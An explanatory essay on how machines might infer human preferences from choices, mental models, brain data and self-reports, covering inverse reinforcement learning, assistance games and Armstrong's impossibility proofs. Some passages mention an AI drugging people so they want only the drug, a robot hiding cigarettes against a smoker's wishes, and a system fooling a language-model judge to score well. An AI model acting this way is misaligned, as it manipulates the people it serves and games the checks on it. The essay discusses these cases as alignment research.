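# Inferring human preferences from mental models, brain data and introspection

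## Choices, inner states and the machine that must learn what a person wants

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence about them. Economists use it to explain what people buy, and computer scientists use it to give a machine the same goal as the person it serves. The evidence is usually a record of choices: what somebody bought, ate, clicked on or walked past. In a smaller body of research, researchers start from the fact that preferences have a physical basis in the brain. They study whether a machine could infer preferences from the mental models people use to picture their options, from recordings of neural activity, or from what people report when they introspect.

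In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a person's ranking of one thing, X, above another, Y. A person can prefer X to Y even if X is not better.

Suppose a household robot shops and cleans for someone who buys a packet of cigarettes most days and says, about as often, that they want to quit. The robot has to decide whether to put cigarettes on the shopping list. Such people are common. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues found in *Adult Smoking Cessation* that 67.7% of the 28.8 million adults who smoked in the United States in 2022 wanted to quit, and that 53.3% tried. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, fewer than one in ten succeed in any given year.

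### What the purchases reveal

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest form of this idea, called revealed preference, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y. By this definition, a smoker who takes cigarettes from a shelf that also holds nicotine gum, and never takes the gum when cigarettes are there, prefers cigarettes to gum, even if they say otherwise.

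Inferring preferences from choices requires the choices to be consistent. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks X when Y is available, they must not pick Y over X from any other set that contains both. A smoker breaks this axiom if they choose cigarettes when a shop offers only cigarettes and gum, but choose gum once the shop adds nicotine patches. No single ranking of the three products can reproduce both choices.

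Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the objections it collects apply to the smoker. Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants, so someone who thinks that quitting is pointless after thirty years will keep buying cigarettes, whatever they would prefer. People also have preferences between things they cannot choose between. The smoker might most want to be free of the craving, which is not something they can buy. An economist who only needs to forecast cigarette sales can often ignore these objections, but the robot must account for them because it has to act for the smoker in situations that the purchase record does not cover.

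Inverse reinforcement learning extends revealed preference from single purchases to whole courses of action. Ng and Russell set out the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. A policy maps every situation to what the person does in it. Ordinary planning starts with a reward function and finds the policy that earns the most reward, while the inverse method starts with the policy and finds reward functions that would make it the best one. There are always many such functions, including any that gives every outcome the same number, since that makes all behaviour optimal.

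Nobody always behaves optimally, so researchers usually allow for noise. In the most common model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β · U(c)). Here U(c) is how much the person can expect to get out of c, and β measures how reliably they pick what they want. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect consistency. If the smoker buys cigarettes on nine shop visits out of ten, then β times the difference in U between buying and not buying must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The model can fit that figure equally well with a strong desire to smoke and a low β or with a weaker desire and a higher β.

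A worse difficulty is that lapses are not random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoker's behavior well and still be wrong about their preferences. Their own model allows for temptation by using hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

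In the demonstration, a simulated walker goes out for a meal three times and ends up at a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Under a model without temptation, the walker prefers donuts and the café visit is noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café but gave in to temptation on the way. The route is also evidence. A walker who takes a long detour around the donut shop has probably foreseen the temptation, and a smoker who crosses the road to avoid the kiosk gives the robot the same kind of clue.

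Still, 0.59 is close to chance, and the model reaches it only because its designers included temptation among the possible explanations. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that for people who discount in this way, behaviour alone is generally not enough to determine the best course of action. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes a more general limit. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing a person cannot reveal both their preferences and how rational they are without normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake.

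### The assistance game

A robot that learned the smoker's reward function perfectly should not then adopt it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches its owner's mornings. It should learn that the owner wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. They also object to assuming that the person acts alone while the machine watches, because making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody else to make it.

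Their alternative, the assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the reward given by the human's reward function. A parameter, θ, determines that function. Only the human sees θ at the start, but both players know the prior probability of each value. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's action. The robot uses these observations to update its probabilities for θ. Because the players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, even though no rule requires it.

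In a small example from the paper, the human teaches the robot their preferences through what they make. The human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. With θ at 0.49, the human likes staples very slightly better, so acting alone they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this at face value would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 of reward, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

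All of this assumes that the human has a fixed reward function and knows it, and that the robot learns about the human's mind only through the human's actions. Later work has kept much of this picture. For example, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still starts from an objective that the human knows and the robot at first does not.

The smoker fits this game badly. Let θ stand for how much they want to smoke compared with how much they want to quit. A smoker who knew that θ favoured quitting would stop buying cigarettes and tell the robot to keep them out of the house, while one who knew that θ favoured smoking would have little reason to keep saying they wanted to quit. Buying cigarettes every day while talking every day of quitting is not a good strategy for any value of θ. The robot has to treat either the purchases or the words as errors, and the rules of the game do not specify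 which.

The picture has one advantage. If the person's preferences, θ, are set before the game begins and cannot change, the robot gains nothing by trying to influence them.

### A mind made of tissue

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent dualistic if it stands outside the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can harm them. An embedded agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, has no clean boundary with them, and can be changed by them. An assistance game treats the human as dualistic, a private number that produces actions, whereas the smoker is an embedded agent.

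The LessWrong essay *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* examines what this means for a machine that is trying to learn what people want. One consequence is that a person has no official output channel. A machine that reads its user's wishes from a keyboard would mistake a cat's steps on the keys for the user's wishes. If the robot reads the smoker's wishes from a list on the fridge, it would make the same mistake when a visitor adds cigarettes to the list. Another consequence is that what people want depends on their physical state, such as whether they are drunk or hungry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that eating varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones. For the smoker, the obvious variable is the time since the last cigarette.

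A commenter under the essay thinks the difficulty is overblown because machines will learn enough common sense from their training to handle such cases, much as a human assistant does. A reply grants that a machine with common sense would notice the cat, but argues that if its objective refers to the keyboard, it has no reason to apply that common sense. The reply seems right, because a machine can work out what the smoker meant without having that as its goal.

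In a physical person, then, θ would be a state of tissue. An instrument could in principle measure it, so the robot would no longer have to wait for the smoker to act. Something could also alter it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about the drug, and point out that a machine tasked with satisfying human preferences could make its task very easy by handing the drug out. Nicotine is a mild existing example. Better access to a person's inner states would give a machine more ways to change them as well as read them.

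It is also an open question whether the brain stores anything as simple as a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and some psychologists hold that they do this at the moment someone asks. On that view, the brain computes a value for smoking versus quitting on request instead of storing one, and it might produce a different value later the same day.

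### What each inner source would add

A mental model is a person's working picture of how some part of the world behaves, which they can use to imagine what will happen. The smoker may picture an evening without cigarettes, expect to be miserable until bedtime, and buy a packet. A robot with access to this mental model could see that the purchase depends on a prediction and check whether it is accurate. Behaviour alone often doesn't reveal this kind of fact. In another example from Evans and colleagues, a walker takes a roundabout route in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. The walker may be avoiding the donuts, or may have been heading for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. Both explanations are consistent with the route, but knowing what the walker believed would distinguish them.

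Neural data would add evidence from moments when the smoker neither does nor says anything. The robot could compare how the smoker's brain responds to a packet on the table before the first cigarette of the day and just after it. If the response was strong before and nearly gone after, that would suggest that the morning purchase follows a passing bodily state more than a settled view about smoking. But an interpreter needs assumptions beyond the recording to decide whether a given burst of activity is craving, liking or approval, and whether craving ought to count as a preference at all.

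Introspective reports, which are what people say about their own states, can describe wants that purchases express poorly. The encyclopedia's example is the addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Smokers do act on such wants, as the half who tried to quit in 2022 did, but "I want to quit" is far more specific evidence than a cigarette purchase not made. It is also easy to say. The smoker may be saying what the family wants to hear, and may sincerely believe it.

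A person's spoken report of what they want reaches the robot as sound, so it is also behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to treat such a report, either as a verbal act on a par with picking up a packet or as testimony from someone with privileged access to their own mind. Only the second makes the report introspective evidence, and it depends on the speaker having introspected accurately.

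### Prediction, preference and welfare

A robot could use any of this evidence to predict what the smoker will choose, to learn what the smoker prefers, or to learn what is good for the smoker. These are different tasks, and success at one can be mistaken for success at another.

Forecasting behavior is the easiest to score, but a robot can forecast well without learning what people want. If fewer than one smoker in ten quits in a given year, a robot that always predicts "still smoking next year" will be right more than nine times in ten, even though two thirds of smokers want to stop.

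*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares how well AI agents learn people's preferences from their choices and from their written instructions. Each of the 267 participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received the 13 choices and another received the instructions, and each tried to match the participant's own picks in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices matched 74% of the picks and the agent with the instructions matched 71%. An agent given only two past choices did as well as the one given instructions. The gap closed when an AI wrote the instructions, so much of the problem was that participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. Participants picked the agent that served them better about as often as they would have by chance.

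That is useful to anyone building a shopping agent, though the gap is small and lotteries are not addictive. The scoring method matters more here. Ellis and Huang scored both agents against later choices, so whenever a person stated a preference and then chose against it, the statement was counted as wrong. Under that method, the smoker's "I want to quit" would count only as a bad prediction if the smoking continued.

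There is no such yardstick for what the smoker prefers. One proposal is to ask what they would want if they were informed and reasoning well. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that this means applying a corrective filter to observed preferences, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. Somebody has to decide that the wish to quit is the smoker's real preference and that the craving is a distortion. That seems plausible for this smoker, but it would be a mistake about one who knows the risks, enjoys every cigarette and talks of quitting only to end arguments.

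The contented smoker also shows why welfare is a separate matter from preference. Gabriel lists addiction among the reasons people prefer things that harm them, and treats a person's interests as a distinct target from their preferences, even well-informed ones. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. If it means getting what one wants, the contented smoker is doing well. If it depends on material conditions such as health, the smoker is not, and if it is a state of mind such as happiness, the answer may change between the ages of forty and seventy. A robot that hid the cigarettes for the smoker's own good would be acting on one of these views, and it could not work out which view is right even from a perfect scan of the smoker's brain.

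## What proofs show about inferring preferences from behaviour and from mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot reveal both what a person wants and how rational they are, even to a robot that could predict everything the person would do. They also partly prove and partly conjecture that preferring simple explanations does not help. This difficulty adds to an older, milder ambiguity that economists and engineers have mostly learned to tolerate.

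### Ambiguity in a rational chooser

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, in which researchers infer preferences from long sequences of choices. Researchers in both assume that people are rational, meaning they maximise expected reward given their beliefs. Even under this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

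*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact extent of the ambiguity. Each situation s can be assigned any number Φ(s). Behaviour stays the same if we add Φ(s) to the reward for acting in s and subtract the average Φ of the situations that may come next, multiplied by the discount factor β (the rate at which the person marks down later rewards). Over a whole course of action, these additions and subtractions cancel except for the Φ of the starting situation, which no choice can alter. No amount of behavioural data can therefore reveal which version of the reward is the person's own.

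Economists get round this by fixing the reward of one action in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for abandoning the story at zero and measured everything else against it. Without such an anchor, a learned reward can fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust also describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot failed completely when its training method had mixed up the reward with the way its body happened to move, but found a new way to crawl when the method had separated the two.

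Beliefs raise a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's world model, meaning its picture of how things work.

Assuming that people act rationally works well enough for some purposes. Engineers at Google fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published use of the method. Drivers mostly do want to reach their destinations, but it is much less clear that the smoker's purchases follow from what the smoker wants.

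### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that people are rational and model a person as a reward function, R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner, p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person if p(R) is the policy that the person follows. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works from the start, so that any failure to infer R cannot be due to a lack of data.

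Their first theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The one-line proof is that a planner which returns the observed policy for every input turns any reward function into that policy.

Take somebody who always picks tea over coffee. All five of these pairs produce that behaviour:

| Pair | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | What a robot should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
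| Likes tea | 0.6 | 0.2 | Picks the higher number | Tea |
| Creature of habit | 0.2 | 0.6 | Repeats the last order | Coffee |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher number | Tea |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower number | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks tea, whatever the numbers | Either |

A friend of the tea drinker might offer either of the top two pairs as an explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate, because each puts all of the person's behaviour into either the planner or the reward function and leaves almost nothing in the other. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. In the anti-greedy pair, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives -1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything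 else. In the indifferent pair, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner contains the person's policy.

Under the greedy pair, nobody ever makes a mistake. That seems harmless for a tea drinker who likes tea, but a smoker who buys a packet three days into an attempt to quit also scores 1 for buying it, as does anyone who dials a wrong number. A robot that relied on this pair would help the smoker relapse. Under the anti-greedy pair, people get every decision wrong, taking −1 when they could have had 0. The indifferent pair gives the robot no reason to do anything.

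A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would have. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that when a machine knows this little about the reward function, any policy it adopts has at least half the maximum possible regret for some reward function. Suppose one drink is worth 1 to the tea drinker and the other −1, and the robot doesn't know which. If it serves tea when they wanted coffee, the regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, the expected regret is 1 whichever drink they wanted, and no other strategy guarantees less.

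More observation would not help, because the observer already knows the policy in full. Asking the person would not help either, because speech is part of the policy too. A suitable planner can explain away the statement "I only drink tea out of habit" as easily as it can explain the tea drinking. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is.

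### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists always have more theories than the data can separate, and they choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong argues that this preference is not enough for machine learning to infer a person's biases and reward function together. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who reposted the argument, wrote that this can't be done "without more assumptions."

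Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of an object. A million repetitions of the word "tea" have low complexity, since a one-line loop will print them. A record of a million coin tosses can almost never be printed by a program much shorter than the record. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.

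To illustrate the proof with invented figures, suppose the shortest program for the tea drinker's entire policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function yields the policy, and the instruction to do that is short, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines. The indifferent pair, for instance, adds only "return this policy" and "the reward is zero". If the extra lines take 50 bits, each degenerate pair is 1,000,050 bits long, which is close to the shortest possible length for a compatible pair.

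A second proof concerns the sign of the reward. In the pair where the person likes tea, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.2 and the planner picks the higher. If we negate the rewards and have the planner pick the lower, the person still drinks tea. The new program differs from the old by a few characters, and whether it is slightly longer or shorter depends on arbitrary details of the programming language. So a simplicity prior gives no principled way to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite, even though an ordinary observer would find one of the two descriptions absurd.

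Both proofs require a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as "pick the highest" and "flip the sign". The theorem would be false in a language designed so that the single character 0 stood for the sensible pair. Ordinary languages easily meet the requirement, though computer scientists have never agreed on what makes a language reasonable in general.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider several repairs. One is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. The greedy pair can avoid this penalty if its planner can read the reward function's code, detect that it is a wrapped copy of the policy, and run the policy once. Otherwise the planner must call the reward function once for each option, and each call runs the whole policy. Another repair is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three standard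 degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half.

### The part that remains a conjecture

None of this proves that a simplicity prior would make the sensible pair less likely than the degenerate ones. If the pair that human judges would endorse were the shortest, at 1,000,000 bits, it would be 50 bits shorter than the degenerate pairs, and the prior would make it 2⁵⁰ times as likely as any one of them. The prior goes wrong in the way Armstrong and Mindermann fear only if the sensible pair is much longer, say 1,200,000 bits. They conjecture that it is, but their arguments are mostly qualitative.

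Their main argument is that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. The pair has to specify how strong anchoring is for this person and this product, not just that it exists, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Likewise, a pair that describes the tea drinker as a creature of habit has to specify how strong the habit is on each occasion and how much they would have enjoyed the coffee they never order.

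Human judges also disagree about such details. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who argue over a well-known puzzle about gambles sometimes change their minds about which answer is rational. A particular pair therefore contains information about who drew it up that is not in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years and have not found one. Armstrong later summarised these arguments in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* by claiming that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy.

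One critic objected that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions, and these pairs can also be degenerate, such as an empty starting state with a law that lists everything that will ever happen. The critic also observed that something can contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to generate it. For example, a short program that generates a long number also contains information that the number doesn't, such as how someone chose to write the program. So the sensible pair might contain a great deal of information and still be the shortest description of the tea drinker's behaviour.

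Armstrong replied that a sensible pair generates both the policy and a measure of how far the person falls short in each situation. The pair must therefore be longer than the policy, unless that measure can be derived from the policy in some simple way. The critic answered that this assumes what is in dispute. Armstrong granted that a simple derivation might exist, but he counted the failure to find one as evidence against it.

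The critic seems right that the conjecture is open, but the comparison with physics is weaker for signs. An engineer whose theory contains a pair of cancelling minus signs will build the same bridge as everyone else, because the theory makes the same predictions. A robot whose account of the tea drinker contains such a pair will also correctly predict that the person chooses tea, but it will serve coffee, because it acts only on the inferred preference, which has the wrong sign.

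### What opening the box adds

An appendix to the Occam's razor paper gives a case in which knowing the mechanism does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. Combined with the cards on the table, her hand is very strong, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they both show their cards. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win it. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and be calling to lose to him and flatter his ego. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and her action fits both.

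Now suppose Alice is a program and someone reads the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. The reader can tell from the code which version this is, provided that the variable named "Bob's behaviour" really stands for Bob's behaviour, but a brain has no variable names to read.

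In 2020 Armstrong used this proviso to distinguish three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer knows only the agent's policy. White-box access adds the algorithm, including its modules and their connections. Structured white-box access adds labels for each module's purpose, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector". People have some black-box access to one another because they can watch what others do. They also have some structured white-box access because they have a theory of mind, the everyday ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others. For example, when a speaker freezes on stage, the audience knows that the speaker is afraid.

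An observer cannot deduce one level from the level before it. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, since one can always add a component that does nothing. Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for choosing among these algorithms, and engineers who reconstruct hidden systems can also consider what they need the model for. Simplicity fails at the step from the algorithm to the labels, which is where the Occam's razor result applies.

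A very small circuit shows why. Suppose the robot can inspect the mechanism in the tea drinker's head that chooses between drinks. One wire carries a signal of 0.8 when tea is on offer, and another carries 0.2 when coffee is. A comparator picks the drink with the larger signal. The robot understands this mechanism completely. It could raise the coffee signal to 0.9 and correctly predict that the person will switch to coffee.

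We could label the wires as carrying the value of each drink, with the comparator choosing the most valued one. We could also label them as carrying aversion, with the comparator choosing the drink the person is most averse to. Both labels fit the wiring, the numbers and the result of every experiment on the circuit. The robot should make tea if the signals are value, but coffee if they are aversion, because the person has then spent years drinking the one they dislike more. The signals could also represent how familiar each drink is, which would make the circuit a habit. Or they could be beliefs about how safe each drink is, in which case the comparator contains the preference, which is for safety. The economist Douglas Bernheim makes the same point about actual brains, whose regions don't come labelled with their functions.

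So white-box access helps narrow the possible labels, but it doesn't determine which one is correct. With it, the robot can predict what would happen if the coffee signal rose and, in Alice's case, distinguish two hypotheses that it could not tell apart from the call alone.

Natural selection would hardly build a creature that sought out what it disliked, but this objection relies on information from outside the circuit. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version of the idea, in which apparent biases turn out to be sensible shortcuts for the environment in which humans evolved. They think it would be extremely hard to carry out, and that it wrongly treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. For example, evolution might explain why a diabetic craves sugar without showing that they want to eat it.

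### Whether there is anything there to label

A commenter suggested to Armstrong that perhaps no part of the mechanism is the preference. Someone could describe the brain with parameters a, b, c and d, and calculate the person's preferences from all four, even though the brain never does that calculation. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and added that an interpretation may still be clear and useful once people have worked to define it.

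He had already gone further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019), where he argues that "this agent has these preferences" is not a fact about the world. This builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong instead wants to know what people's preferences are in order to satisfy them. He suggests that people easily agree about what someone's preferences are because evolution has given them all much the same machinery for empathy. An observer without that machinery who knew every fact about human behaviour could conclude that humans are perfectly rational, and "would not be wrong".

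A reader who had prompted the essay was not persuaded, and compared preferences to temperature. Whether a temperature scale runs up or down is arbitrary, but some things are still hotter than others. In the same way, the reader argued, the many reward functions that fit a person are modelling choices, but the person's liking for one life over another is a real emotional state. Armstrong maintained that a generic observer would not find any particular set of preferences in a person, and that it is enough for people to have preferences by their own judgement.

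The comparison gives some support to both sides. A temperature scale that runs backwards causes no trouble because ice melts when it gets warmer, so anyone can check which way the numbers go. If liking is a definite state with reliable signs, something in a person may provide a similar check. But somebody has to say which signs count, and that choice is already an assumption of the kind Armstrong says the robot needs.

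A more practical objection is that dividing a description into modules can make it shorter, as it usually does when good programmers divide code into reusable parts. When hockey teams switch ends at the start of the second period, every player's movements reverse. This is much easier to describe if each team has a goal it is trying to score in than if the movements are listed afresh. If a short description of human behaviour also needs a module for what the person is after, then the sensible labels may be the simple ones after all. Armstrong replied that the division that best compresses behaviour is unlikely to be the one that best separates preferences from everything else, though he allowed that it might be and called the question worth investigating empirically.

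The hockey example is evidence against the indifferent pair, which has no goal to switch. It does not help determine the sign of the preferences, because a team that wants to lose but is very bad at losing would also change direction in the second period, and the description of that team is equally modular.

### Assumptions that narrow the labels

In his work on levels of access, Armstrong widens normative assumptions into structural assumptions, since some of the missing premises concern beliefs or the layout of the mind rather than values. The weakest structural assumptions only specify a diagram, for example one in which observations feed into beliefs and preferences, which both feed into an action selector. Such a diagram isn't enough to identify preferences, because the labels for beliefs and preferences can be swapped without changing it. The parts labelled beliefs and preferences can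 also do nothing but pass information along, while the action selector contains the rest of the mind, which is the indifferent pair again. Favouring simpler models makes this problem worse, because a diagram without real boundaries is shorter to write down.

Richer assumptions do better. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If the tea signal drops from 0.8 to 0.1 the moment the person hears that the milk is off, and recovers when somebody brings a fresh carton, then on this assumption the signal is closer to a belief about the tea than to a settled taste for it. Other examples are that a red face and shouting mean anger, and that a sudden change of preferences tends to come with a personal crisis. Armstrong hopes to collect enough of these assumptions that only something that is plainly a preference could satisfy them all. To get around the result,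 he has also proposed starting from partial preferences, which are comparisons within a person's own mental models.

Each assumption can give the wrong result. A smoker's craving rises and falls several times a day, so the rule about slow change would classify it as a belief, or at least not as a preference. Some people would welcome that conclusion, but it comes from the rule rather than from a discovery about the smoker's brain. The rule also doesn't determine whether the tea signal represents liking or disliking. To determine that, the robot needs a further premise, perhaps that people smile at what they like.

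Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how many such premises would be needed. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough. Researchers tell the algorithm that anchoring is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, and it sorts the rest of the mind into preferences, beliefs and biases much as a person would. In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too messy for a few examples to be enough. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control have little in common with anchoring or with one another, and some biases look more like preferences than like other biases.

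One suggestion for reducing the number of premises needed is to compare what people do with what they approve of. A person's underlying preferences should be the same in both cases, so any difference must come from bias. The smoker buys cigarettes but approves of quitting, and people in general endorse more patient choices than they make. Approval would give the robot a second source of evidence, but it has biases of its own.

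de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a structural assumption with a wider reach. People care about far more than they ever get to show in their actions, so a machine has to extrapolate from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, and that a machine could therefore infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If the smoker wants to quit so as to see their grandchildren grow up, the robot can guess how they would feel about a heart check-up that they have never had to decide on. The guess is only as good as the assumption that the smoker's values hang together in this way.

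### Learning the labels from people

Researchers have since found that even a small mistake about the planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these results. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of how people behave almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The common model of noisy choice, for instance, reliably identifies the best course of action only if people take the best action more often than any other. A smoker who would rather not buy cigarettes but buys them on nine shop visits out of ten doesn't meet that condition. Hong and colleagues found in 2023 that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

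Schwarzer and colleagues propose doing without a model of the planner. They collect examples of behaviour together with the reward function behind each one, and train a neural network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. One part of the network condenses several examples of behaviour into a summary of the task. Another uses the summary to predict the reward in a new situation. They prove that with enough data the method becomes as accurate as the evidence allows, however badly the demonstrators perform. It came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of irrational behaviour, and did well on simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for an object or picks it up and moves it.

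This is consistent with the impossibility result. The method works only if people behave the same way in training as in use and somebody knows the true reward for each training example. Knowing the reward is easy for a robot arm, because the experimenters set the task. For smokers, somebody would have to write down how much each of several thousand people truly wants to quit, and those numbers would introduce the normative assumptions.

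Language models may have already learned such labels. People often write about what others want and where they went wrong, and a model trained on that writing learns their assumptions along with the facts. Armstrong tested this on GPT-3, which is now several generations old. He described the chess champion Garry Kasparov making a poor move in a $700,000 match against a computer, and asked whether Kasparov wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was instead Kasparov's young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage, GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. The move was the same in both cases, and Armstrong concluded that language models can supply the missing assumptions, at least for descriptions in text.

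Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked each to choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model also put values similar to people's on several features of a life, including income, longevity and working conditions.

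This supports the optimistic scenario, but less strongly than it may seem. Agreement over which life to choose only concerns people's choices, and the theorem allows a model to predict those perfectly with any labelling of their preferences. The Kasparov test is more relevant because it concerns motive, but it includes only a handful of easy cases. A harder test would use people like the smoker, whose friends disagree about whether the craving or the resolution is the real preference. A model that has learned from all of those friends will also have learned that they disagree.

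Armstrong also worries that a machine acting on the labels, with a goal such as "ensure human flourishing", could make the goal easier to reach by letting the words drift from their usual meaning. Some of his readers thought this unlikely in a language model, which has nothing to gain from changing what "flourishing" means. Armstrong answered that a separate system, set to get high scores from the language model, would still gain by fooling it.

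## Armstrong's proposal to build a utility function from mental models

A robot that cannot work out what a person wants from their behaviour needs another source of evidence. In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that uses people's mental models. He sets out how to collect the preferences in those models and combine them into a utility function, which ranks all possible outcomes or histories for that person on a single scale. He gave the plan a little over a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of containing ideas that would help other methods.

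Armstrong's proposal involves finding the pieces of a person's preferences and joining them into a utility function. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said that people have strong opinions mostly about how to join the pieces, because they can see how they would do it differently. He considers finding the pieces more important because it determines what a preference is made of.

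### Comparisons inside a mental model

Armstrong proposes building the utility function from partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes inside a mental model, varying one thing and holding the rest fixed. Armstrong's examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. The smoker makes such a comparison when they picture this evening with and without a cigarette and prefer the evening with one. Other details, such as the weather and the government, are either the same in both pictures or left out.

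Armstrong explains his focus on mental models with a story about evolution, which he offers as inspiration rather than accurate history. Newly hatched turtles need only an instinct to crawl towards the light. This instinct used to lead them to the sea, but it fails on a beach with street lamps. An animal that plans must picture where its actions would lead and mark some results as better than others, or it would have no basis for choosing between plans. Such animals evolved messily, so Armstrong expects a person to have many small models for particular occasions, with slightly different things marked as good in each.

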